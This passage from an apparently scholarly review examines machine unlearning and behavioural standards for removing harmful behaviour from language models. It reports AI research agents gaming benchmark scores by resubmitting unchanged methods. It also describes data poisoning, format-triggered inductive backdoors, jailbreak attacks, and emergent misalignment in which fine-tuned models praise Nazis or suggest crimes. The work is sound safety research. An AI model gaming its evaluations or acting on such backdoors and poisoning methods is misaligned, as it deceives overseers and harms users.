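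### Experiments with partly identified bad data

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, had already tested what happens when a developer finds only some of the data behind a fault. In their scenario, a developer checks a random part of a huge dataset, discovers that someone has corrupted some of it, and wants to repair the trained model without knowing what else is corrupt or what kind of corruption it is. If the developer retrains without the corrupt examples found so far, the rest stay in the training data and can still cause the fault.

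The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, and corrupted the data in two ways. In the poisoning test, they added a white patch covering 0.3% of the pixels to the bottom right corner of some images and relabelled those images as one class. The model learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. In the interclass confusion test, they took two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swapped the labels of half the images in each. They corrupted 1% of the training data in each experiment, except in the confusion test on CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, where they needed 10% to see a clear effect.

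They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images, in steps of 10%, and measured accuracy on new images of the affected kind. They compared five methods:

- retraining from scratch without the identified images;
- further training of the original model on the remaining data;
- Scrub, which alternates between pushing the model away from its old answers on the forget set and preserving its other answers;
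- BadT, which trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set;
- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the remaining data.

Retraining gave the best accuracy when all the corrupted images had been identified. But in the poisoning test, it brought no improvement unless the developer had found at least 80% of them. When 70% had been found, 150 of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images remained among nearly 50,000, enough to preserve the fault. Scrub, BadT and further training also did poorly. The pattern was similar when Goel and colleagues poisoned only 0.2% of the data. In the confusion test, the results of retraining improved steadily as more of the mislabelled images were identified.

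SSD removed the effect of the poison with only 10% of the poisoned images identified. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) states that existing methods degrade rapidly below 80%, which is too sweeping given this result. But SSD also lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by an average of about 9 points, from 90.5%, and its success depended heavily on its settings. SSD gave no improvement on interclass confusion.

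Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to where the two faults are located in the network. A few weights mattered up to about 800 times as much for the poisoned images as for the rest, so shrinking them broke the link between the white patch and the wrong label. For the confused classes, no weight had a ratio above 200, and the effect seemed to be spread over many weights. Reckless advice may be more like the confused classes than the white patch, since the assistant gives it about many complaints and in many wordings. Nobody has shown this, but it would be risky to assume that SSD would work as well on reckless advice as it did on the poisoned images.

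Scrub did well in one further experiment, in which a model had to classify poisoned lymph node scans as showing cancer or not. With only two labels, pushing the model away from the wrong one moves it to the right one. An assistant pushed away from one reckless answer has many others available, some of them just as bad.

How easily a method generalises from a partial forget set also depends on how regular the unwanted pattern is. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods on random label errors, which have nothing in common, on interclass confusion, and on a highly regular poison trigger, with between 10% and 100% of the corrupted data identified. Their method directs the corrupted data to extra neurons, then discards or switches off those neurons. They report strong results across all these conditions, whereas earlier methods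 failed outside the conditions they were designed for.

These experiments support the distinction between the two reference models, but they don't show that anyone can match the wider one in a language model. All of them used image classifiers, and the researchers knew the full source set because they had made it. Goel and colleagues also assumed that the identified images were a random sample of the corrupted ones. A developer who relies on user complaints might flag 50 dialogues that are nearly all about chest pain, and a method would then have to generalise from those to headaches and drug doses. The researchers also scored accuracy on affected and unaffected images, and used the model retrained without any corrupted data only as a benchmark for those scores. Matching its accuracy is a much weaker requirement than producing an indistinguishable distribution of models.

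### Defining the target by distributions

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, offer an alternative that sets the target by distance. Let p₁ be the distribution of unwanted data, p₂ the distribution of data to keep, and p the distribution after editing. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over data x drawn from q. It shows how much worse p predicts data from q than q itself does. For chosen thresholds α and β, the edited data has to satisfy

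KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ β.

The edited data must therefore be at least a distance α from the unwanted data while staying close enough to the rest. The developer finds the smallest set of examples whose deletion achieves this, then retrains on what is left. If the task is to predict answers from questions, Allouah and colleagues prove that the best predictor for the edited data does worse on the unwanted data than the best predictor for that data, by at least α minus the part of the distance that comes from the questions alone. That part is subtracted because a dataset could be far from the reckless dialogues just by having few medical questions, even if its answers to them were no better.

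A threshold of this kind can require more than the removal of the unwanted data. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are bell curves with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1, so that KL(p₁‖p₂) = 2. If the edited data matches p₂ exactly, it reaches α = 2 with no loss. To reach α = 4.5, it would need a mean of 3, beyond the data to be kept, at a cost of β = 0.5. In general, for bell curves with a shared spread, the lowest possible cost is

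β = (√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))², for α ≥ KL(p₁‖p₂).

A model retrained on p₂ alone would fail the threshold of 4.5, even though it had never seen unwanted data. Triantafillou and colleagues avoid this by defining the target as what retraining without the full source set would produce. Allouah and colleagues' condition on data, however, is easier for the developer to check than the distribution of whole networks.

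Their experiments also provide the closest real parallel to the invented dialogues. They trained a toxicity detector on online comments, 8.6% of which contained one of five common profanities. They then deleted increasing shares of these profane comments and retrained the detector each time. It continued to catch about 88% of profane test comments until they had removed roughly 80% of those in the training data. With random deletion, they had to remove 95% to bring the figure down to about 70%. Deleting a small random sample of the profane comments had almost no effect, much like deleting the 50 flagged dialogues.

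Choosing carefully which examples to delete helps somewhat. In the basic method, the developer finds the average of the data to keep, deletes the unwanted examples farthest from it and retrains. Using a variant that also considers the average of the unwanted data, Allouah and colleagues halved an image classifier's accuracy on cats by deleting 50% of the cat photographs, whereas random deletion had to remove 80%. The published version, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2026), reports strong effects from deleting 15–82% less data than removing the whole unwanted domain would. But halving a detector's or classifier's accuracy is far from removing a harmful behaviour, and in the toxicity experiment "forgetting" meant that the detector missed more abuse.

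Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the divergence with a test in which an observer tries to tell two datasets apart. The edited data must be at least as easy to distinguish from the unwanted data as two chosen reference distributions are from each other, and at least as hard to distinguish from the retained data as a second pair. If the first pair is two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart, the probability of some event must differ by at least 68 percentage points between the edited and unwanted data. This makes the thresholds easier to interpret.

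Neither approach identifies the unwanted data. Pandey and Kulkarni state that an earlier process must supply separate samples of unwanted and retained data. With only 50 dialogues flagged, the other 950 would count as data to keep, and the second condition would protect them.

### Which behaviours have a full source set

The wider definition depends on S_full, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that a developer may be unable to specify it. A forget set that omits some examples doesn't determine the behaviour. Fifty dialogues about chest pain could be a sample of reckless advice on chest pain, reckless medical advice or careless answers in general. Each behaviour has a different full source set and a different reference model. The algorithm can't match all three, and it receives only the model, the forget set and the training data, so somebody has to tell it which behaviour to remove.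 The wider definition therefore still requires the policy choice that Yoon and colleagues described, in the form of choosing B.

A model trained to forget the steps for committing theft may also lose the steps for making a bomb, perhaps because harmful answers have something in common inside the model. Triantafillou and colleagues cite this result as successful generalisation and interpret it as removing the ability to respond harmfully. The method has generalised well if B is harmful answers in general, but it has removed too much if B is advice on theft.

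They also acknowledge that researchers who work with large pretrained models usually don't control the training data or know which examples produced a behaviour. The forget set may never have been in the training data. They suggest broadening the definition to allow this, but don't work out how. This is a serious gap, because they list dangerous knowledge in language models among the main uses of the wider definition, and this is the area where researchers most often write or collect their own forget sets.

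The definition also excludes general capabilities. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which an image model can learn from almost any photographs, so there is no natural subset to leave out. The same reasoning would exclude fluent persuasion or programming skill, even where a harmful behaviour depends on them.

Planted faults fit the definition best. An attacker who poisons a dataset adds particular examples, so a full source set exists even if the developer can't find all of it. Habits that a model copied from recognisable examples in its fine-tuning data also fit, because the developer holds that data and could in principle read and label it. Specialised knowledge fits too if it appears in a limited number of documents and doesn't follow from more general material. A behaviour with several or joint causes may have no set of examples that captures it.

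The wider definition covers the reckless assistant if its training data contains dialogues like the 1,000 invented ones. If the data contains no reckless advice, S_full is empty and the reference model is the original model trained again. The definition would then require the assistant to keep giving reckless advice.

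## The view that removal should be judged by the behaviour itself

Researchers who use unlearning for safety often test whether the model still behaves badly and whether it has stayed useful, without comparing it with a retrained model. This standard never requires the model to keep a harmful behaviour.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) define forgetting in terms of examples of unwanted knowledge or behaviour supplied by the developer. A system has forgotten when it no longer exhibits or retains what the examples demonstrate and its performance on unrelated tasks stays the same. They distinguish this from the indistinguishability that privacy researchers aim for. Their definition covers more than behaviour, because an evaluator can observe what a model exhibits by reading its outputs, but what it retains depends on its weights.

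Barez and colleagues are also pessimistic about reaching the goal. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because a deletion request identifies the data to remove. They warn that in safety work, a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from the harmless knowledge it has kept.

### Reasons for dropping the reference model

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the influence of data from removing a capability. It describes data removal as crucial for protecting intellectual property and capability removal as more practical for safety. In one of its examples, researchers tried to stop a model from generating Harry Potter content, regardless of where the model had learned it. As in the Spiderman example, leaving the original works out of the training data would probably not have been enough.

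A developer who could afford to retrain a model and knew which data to leave out still would not know in advance how the retrained model would behave. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that when unlearning methods don't specify a new answer, the behaviour they are meant to approximate is unpredictable and may include invented facts.

Liu and colleagues give a common training objective for unlearning in language models. The developer looks for weights θ that minimise

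E_{(x, y_f) ∈ D_f}[ℓ(y_f | x; θ)] + λ · E_{(x, y) ∈ D_r}[ℓ(y | x; θ)].

Here D_f holds the forget examples and D_r the examples to preserve. The loss ℓ is high when the model gives an answer a low probability, and y_f is the answer the developer wants in place of the bad one. The number λ sets the weight given to preserving other answers. No retrained model appears in the objective. Liu and colleagues state that D_f doesn't have to come from the training data and that a developer can synthesise it from a description of the unwanted concept.

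Some researchers still use retraining to define the removal of harmful content. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, a March 2026 survey by Xu, Du and colleagues, does so while calling the notion ambiguous for language models. Their own training objective only makes the forget examples less probable and preserves performance on the retain set. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists definition and evaluation among the field's fundamental challenges.

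### An early experiment on harmful answers

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to apply unlearning to the behaviour of language models. They wanted the model's answers to harmful prompts to differ as much as possible from the harmful answers in the forget set, and stated that they were not trying to match a retrained model. The forget set represented a general concept such as harmfulness, so a developer could collect examples for it from user reports or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

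The experiments used OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B, language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The forget set consisted of harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The normal examples came from TruthfulQA, a collection of factual questions. The full method lowered the probability of the harmful answers by gradient ascent, trained the model to answer harmful questions with unrelated text, and limited changes to its predictions on normal questions. The experiments also tested a version without the unrelated text and a baseline that only trained the model further on books.

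The table gives the share of harmful answers to 200 harmful prompts that were not in the forget set. A moderation model classified which answers were harmful.

| Model | Original | Further training on books | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 34.5% | 3% | 7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 52.5% | 1% | 3% |

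The rates on prompts from the forget set were similar. All these figures are rough because they are based on 200 prompts. The 3% for OPT-1.3B represents six harmful answers, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be almost 6%.

Most of the new answers were blank space or nonsense. Yao and colleagues expected this, since they had given the model no examples of good answers. They argued that a developer with few resources should first stop the harmful answers, because a single one can destroy a user's trust. A model retrained without harmful texts would be very unlikely to reply with blanks, so the unlearned models would fail retraining equivalence.

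They met Yao and colleagues' standard partly because the measure of usefulness covered only TruthfulQA questions, so a blank reply to a harmful question did not count as a loss. The developer of the reckless assistant couldn't accept blank replies, because people with chest pain still need an answer. In a variant on OPT-1.3B, Yao and colleagues replaced the unrelated text with the sentence "I can't assist it." The model then gave readable replies and answered harmfully only 3% of the time.

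In a preliminary test, Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent alone to OPT-1.3B. After about 200 batches of training, the answers in the forget set had become extremely improbable, but the model still gave other harmful answers, which a check of the forget set alone would have missed. The harmful answers stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then the model also answered normal questions with nonsense.

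In the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, Yao and colleagues note that many later papers used their method as a baseline. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) is one of them. Later researchers often kept behavioural measures but made the tests harder. *SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured general performance and the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *JPU* (2026) used a collection of 70,000 jailbreak prompts and checked whether the model had become too cautious with harmless requests. *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) kept a form of the older comparison with retraining. The researchers simulated a developer who finds harmful samples in the fine-tuning data, so they could repeat the fine-tuning without those samples.

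### The standard written out

A full behavioural standard has five parts:

- a judge J, which labels an answer y to a prompt x as harmful (1) or not harmful (0), and may be a person, a rule or another model;
- a set of prompts P, with a probability for each that reflects how often it occurs;
- a set E of permitted ways of eliciting the behaviour, such as asking plainly, using a jailbreak, or fine-tuning the model on 100 bad examples before asking;
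- a tolerated rate r of harmful answers;
- a limit c on lost usefulness, measured by a score u on tasks the model should still perform.

Let M₀ be the original model and M the altered one. M passes if, for every method e in E,

Pr[J(x, y) = 1] ≤ r,

where x is a random prompt from P and y is M's answer under e, and if

u(M₀) − u(M) ≤ c.

Neither condition refers to the training data, the forget set or the training algorithm. The forget examples are only a means of changing the model, so the developer can write them or have another model generate them. The conditions also apply to a single finished model, so an owner can't meet them by forging a training log.

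The standard still uses a reference model, the original, but only to measure lost usefulness. Yao and colleagues also used the original model as the reference when they compared answers to normal questions, because they couldn't retrain their models.

For the reckless assistant, J might be a panel of doctors and P the medical questions users send. By choosing J and P, the developer makes the policy choices that Yoon and colleagues described.

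An average over prompts can hide concentrated harm. Suppose the assistant always tells people with one rare set of symptoms to stay at home, and one medical question in 2,000 describes those symptoms. The overall rate is 0.05%, so the model passes a limit of r = 0.1% even though it gives every one of these people harmful advice. The developer could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each kind of complaint.

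### What a clean test can show

Suppose the developer puts 3,000 randomly chosen medical questions to the assistant and finds no reckless answer. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. It equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of reckless answers is at most about 0.1%, which still allows about 1,000 in a million similar questions. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a reckless answer. One reckless answer among the original 3,000 would have raised the bound to about 0.16%.

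The bound applies only to prompts chosen in the same way as the test prompts. A test that uses plainly worded questions about chest pain provides no bound for jailbreaks or for questions about drug doses. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 answers but covers only 30 questions.

Errors by the judge weaken the result further. If the judge misses half of all reckless answers, a run of 3,000 answers with none flagged bounds the true rate at only about 0.2%. If it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, somebody will have to check about 30 of them by hand. Testing for retraining equivalence also involves sampling error, since an evaluator needs many models as well as many prompts.

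### When removal spreads from one harm to another

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, tested whether a model that unlearns some harmful answers also stops giving others. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and used a random half for training. An uncensored language model wrote a harmful answer to each of these 100 requests and GPT-4o wrote a refusal, so the forget set was synthetic. The training data also included 1,000 ordinary conversations, to preserve general performance, but no jailbreaks.

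They tested several methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Refusal training only teaches the model to refuse. Safe Unlearning combines refusal training with a method like NPO, which makes the harmful answers less probable. Circuit Breaker changes the model's internal activations on harmful answers so they no longer resemble the originals. The table shows the results for Llama. The first three columns give the share of harmful answers to the 100 requests left out of training. In the prefilled test, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, and in the PAIR attack, a program repeatedly revises the prompt. The last column gives the share of refusals on 250 harmless requests chosen to look harmful.

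| Method | Plain request | Prefilled answer | PAIR attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 25% | 87% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Refusal training | 17% | 88% | 69% | 4.4% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0% | 15% | 29.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 0% | 0% | 7% | 5.2% |

Under the behavioural standard, this spread is a benefit, because the developer wants harmful answers to stop and can't list them all in advance. Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 100 requests, though, its rate of harmful answers to similar requests could still be as high as about 3%.

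Under strict retraining equivalence, the same spread counts as an error. The 100 synthetic answers were almost certainly not in the training data, so leaving them out would change nothing. The reference model would then be the original model trained again, and it would still explain how to make a bomb. Even if the answers had been in the data, a model retrained without them could have learned about bombs from the rest of the data.

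Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread to similarities among harmful answers. The model's representations of these answers form a cluster separate from those of harmless answers, and the harmful answers often share steps and phrases. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of a key word in one unseen harmful answer fell from 51% to about 0.004%. The probability of the opening word in a harmless answer about business etiquette in Japan fell only from 93.4% to 92.8%.

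The spread can also go too far, and whether it does depends on how the developer measures usefulness. With Safe Unlearning, Llama refused 29.6% of harmless requests that looked harmful. If c allowed five extra refusals per 100 such requests, Safe Unlearning would fail and Circuit Breaker would pass. But the same Safe Unlearning model gave helpful answers to 97% of the 100 harmless questions that Zhang and colleagues wrote on topics closely related to the removed knowledge, such as how a city's water supply works.

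In other cases, the spread didn't go far enough. Zhang and colleagues attacked the altered Llama model with 240 questions from 16 risk categories. It still failed often on subtle harms, such as biased judgements about people, and on requests that are harmful only in some contexts. Reckless medical advice may be a similar problem, because "rest and see how you feel tomorrow" is good advice for a cold but dangerous for a heart attack. A developer shouldn't expect 100 examples that covered bombs to cover this kind of advice too.

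### A current case

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, judged success by behaviour throughout. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. They measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For a benchmark on which a perfect score is 1, the result of a method is

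(score after training − original score) / (1 − original score).

The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, so a method scored zero overall if any one benchmark did not improve. Methods that significantly lowered performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions were rejected.

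They then tested the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. In all ten cases, the top-ranked method beat the original model. Selected methods also did better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is a reason to choose a varied P. None of this required a retrained model or knowledge of which data had caused the failures.

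Chen and colleagues rank methods by improvement and don't set a tolerated rate of misbehaviour, so a developer can't tell from their score whether a model is safe enough. A method that raises good behaviour from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%, and so does one that raises it from 98% to 99.5%, but the first model still misbehaves 10% of the time and the second 0.5%. In the sycophancy runs they used to test parts of their system, the complete system closed 23% to 30% of the gap.

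Chen and colleagues set a fairly loose limit on lost usefulness. They disqualify a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the original's. On a test of 200 questions, a method that lowered accuracy from 70% to 58% would pass. They acknowledge that their methods may also harm abilities they didn't measure.

Choosing the best of many attempts also inflates the result. Chen and colleagues note this about their agents' best scores, each the highest of roughly 150. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. A developer who picks the best of many versions of the assistant has the same problem, so the calculation for 3,000 clean trials holds only if the developer tests the chosen version on fresh prompts. Chen and colleagues list estimating very rare failures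 as an open problem.

### Whether the standard rewards suppression

A model can meet the behavioural standard while whatever produced the bad behaviour remains in its weights. For example, Yao and colleagues also trained models to unlearn false answers to misleading questions. On unseen questions of this kind, the rate of false answers fell from 45.5–60% to 8.5–12.5%. They explain that a model only has to learn to tell misleading questions from normal ones and stop answering the misleading ones. It can do this without losing any false belief. They also warn that if harmful and normal prompts differ in format, a model may learn to react to the format alone.

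Choosing E carefully can guard against this. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, refusal training cut Mistral's rate of harmful answers from 67% to 34% on plain requests, but only from 92% to 85% when the attacker supplied the first words of the answer. A standard that includes these prefilled answers would therefore expose the weakness. Liu and colleagues doubt that prompts and filters produce genuinely unlearned models, partly because jailbreaks can defeat them. Barez and colleagues consider simple benchmark scores unsuitable for real safety decisions and call for adversarial tests, including attempts to retrain the unwanted knowledge into the model.

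E can't include unlimited further training, because a capable model will learn to give reckless advice if someone trains it to. The developer has to limit how much training E includes, but has no retrained model to show how quickly the behaviour should return. The limit can instead depend on who will have access to the model. If the developer runs the assistant as a service and users can only type questions, suppression that withstands everything they might type is enough to protect them. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove a filter or fine-tune the model, so E has to include both. Passing the test justifies only the claim that the behaviour doesn't appear under the methods in E, and the model may still contain what produced it.

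### The overlap with alignment training

The behavioural standard also makes it hard to separate unlearning from alignment training. Yao and colleagues call unlearning an alignment technique and compared it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's preferences between answers. On OPT-1.3B, RLHF reduced harmful answers to unseen prompts to 7.5%, compared with 3% for gradient ascent and 7% for the version with unrelated text. Unlearning took about 2% of RLHF's computing time and needed no examples of good answers. But if r were 10%, all three models would meet the limit on harmful answers, and the RLHF model's text was much more varied than that of the model trained by gradient ascent alone.

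Zhang and colleagues judge whether a method counts as unlearning by how much it lowers the probability of harmful answers. They measure this with perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable to the model. On unseen harmful answers, Llama's perplexity was 1.71 after training on ordinary conversations only, 1.74 after refusal training and 589,000 after Safe Unlearning. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard alignment method that trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Perplexity was 2.2 with one DPO setting and 855,000 with another, so they count DPO as unlearning only under some settings.

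This distinction has some practical value, because the methods that raised perplexity most were generally harder to jailbreak. But it doesn't bring the result any closer to data deletion, because there is no reason to expect unseen harmful answers to be hundreds of thousands of times less predictable to a retrained model than to the original.

The overlap is a good reason not to present behaviour removal as deletion, and it supports Yoon and colleagues' proposal to use another name. But it doesn't give the developer of the reckless assistant a reason to use a different test, because RLHF meets the developer's needs if it stops the reckless advice and preserves the assistant's medical skill.

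Meeting the standard for one behaviour falls far short of aligning a model. Barez and colleagues argue that a model's values emerge from its broader knowledge and capabilities, so removing particular knowledge can't reliably correct them. An assistant could pass every test for reckless medical advice and still give reckless advice about loans or gas leaks.

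## Experiments in which harmful behaviour came from harmless or unrelated data

Under the behavioural standard, the developer of the reckless assistant doesn't need to know where the advice came from. Both forms of retraining equivalence require somebody to name a forget set, which in the wider form must be a sample of the training examples that show the behaviour. Since 2025, several groups have produced harmful behaviour in language models by fine-tuning them on data that contain no example of it, including faulty computer code, innocent facts about a person and lists of numbers.

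### Insecure code

This work began with *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

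About 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing the results, compared with 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, suggest that the selection inflated the 20% figure.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. The secure set paired the same requests with secure code. The educational set kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set produced broad misalignment. The educational control is more relevant to unlearning because its answers were the same as those in the harmful set, so a reviewer who read only the answers could not have told the two sets apart.

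Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational set was harmless because its answers didn't imply bad intentions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on it still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the harmful set, so changing the prompts changed what else the models learned from the same code. But the educational set isn't entirely harmless. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on it seven times. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. In GPT-4o, the classroom prompt raised the figure to only 0.3%.

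### Bad advice and stories of sabotage

Later experiments used data closer to the reckless assistant's subject. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including law, personal finance and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked the copies 44 general questions. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. On average, the subtly wrong answers, which reviewers would find harder to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than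 the obviously wrong ones.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested how far such effects spread. They wrote good and bad answers in three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and for four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summaries). They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the bad answers from one combination of subject and request at a time. Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of request. A developer looking for the training data behind reckless medical advice therefore has more reason to check bad investment advice first than bad summaries of medical articles.

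Training data can cause harmful behaviour without containing any advice. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, some of them about sabotage, then had a user insult the model and ask an unrelated question with a safe and an unsafe option. The model recommended the unsafe option in 8.4% to 64.4% of its answers, depending on the scenario, when the training data included 2,000 sabotage stories, and almost never when it included only 100.

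### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. Of the 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. In ordinary text, the feature with the greatest effect on misalignment responded mostly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

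Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code rewards any change that makes such code more likely, and imitating a malicious character is one such change. A malicious character also behaves harmfully in other ways, so the model starts to praise Nazis as well.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training, though the evidence suggests this is at most part of the cause. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better to begin with deteriorated more, which fits this explanation. But Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also distinguishes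 the effect from a jailbreak, because an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harm.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further evidence that the model's earlier training matters. They could use a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The pattern of bad behaviour therefore seems to be partly in place before the model is trained on the bad data.

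### When the effect does not appear

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if it behaved significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code, which excludes damage that fine-tuning does in general. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs.

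Both of these models have more than 200 billion parameters, but bad advice can misalign much smaller ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. About 45% of its answers to general questions were then misaligned. The other models they tested, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, also became misaligned. Insecure code seems to be a weaker cause of misalignment than bad advice, and small models may resist only insecure code.

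Mixing in ordinary data also reduces the effect, or at least makes it harder to see. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models trained on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary conversations became significantly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found that such models can still misbehave in situations that resemble the bad data. They trained GPT-4o on a mix in which 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but the share rose to 22.3% when it was told to format its answers like Python code.

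Whether a dataset produces a harmful behaviour can also depend on how long the developer trains on it, so examining the data alone can't settle whether it is the source. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment at that point. Schreiber and Goldstein report that stopping early would have avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs where it appeared, while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

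### Ninety harmless answers

A reviewer could find the faults in insecure code and wrong advice. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues instead used items that were each harmless on their own. Dubiński and colleagues describe the dataset as 90 questions about personal matters, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. For example, the answer to a question about a favourite composer was Wagner. Betley and colleagues added 3,000 ordinary instructions and mathematics problems, so the biographical answers made up only about 3% of the data. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format, between a start marker and an end marker.

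After training on this mixture, GPT-4.1 still normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. But when a question asked for the unusual format, the model acted like Hitler and became broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the same data and found that the models gave Hitler's name as their own in 31% of answers with the format. In a separate test with the format, 11% of the models' answers were misaligned. Three of the five researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

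No single answer could have taught the model much, because many people enjoy Wagner's music. But few people fit all 90 answers, and the model presumably knew from pretraining who did. Taking on that person's character was then an efficient way to predict the answers, and the model adopted his opinions too. Paulo and colleagues mention a similar but milder case, in which models trained on facts from a particular century later reasoned as if they lived in that century.

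An attacker might not need to train the model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes tests in which researchers put facts about harmful figures into the prompt. They wrote 16 facts for each of 24 figures, including Stalin and Darth Vader, and made sure that no fact was harmful by itself.

A filter that judged training examples one at a time would probably pass all 90 biographical answers. A reviewer who read them together might recognise the man, and their unusual format would make them easy to find in this dataset. Without that format, a reviewer would have to notice that 90 answers scattered among more than 3,000 examples described the same person.

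### Lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) went further in *Subliminal Learning* and used data with no visible relation to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction that users don't see) telling it to love cats. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
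2. They discard every answer that contains anything except such numbers and the separators between them.
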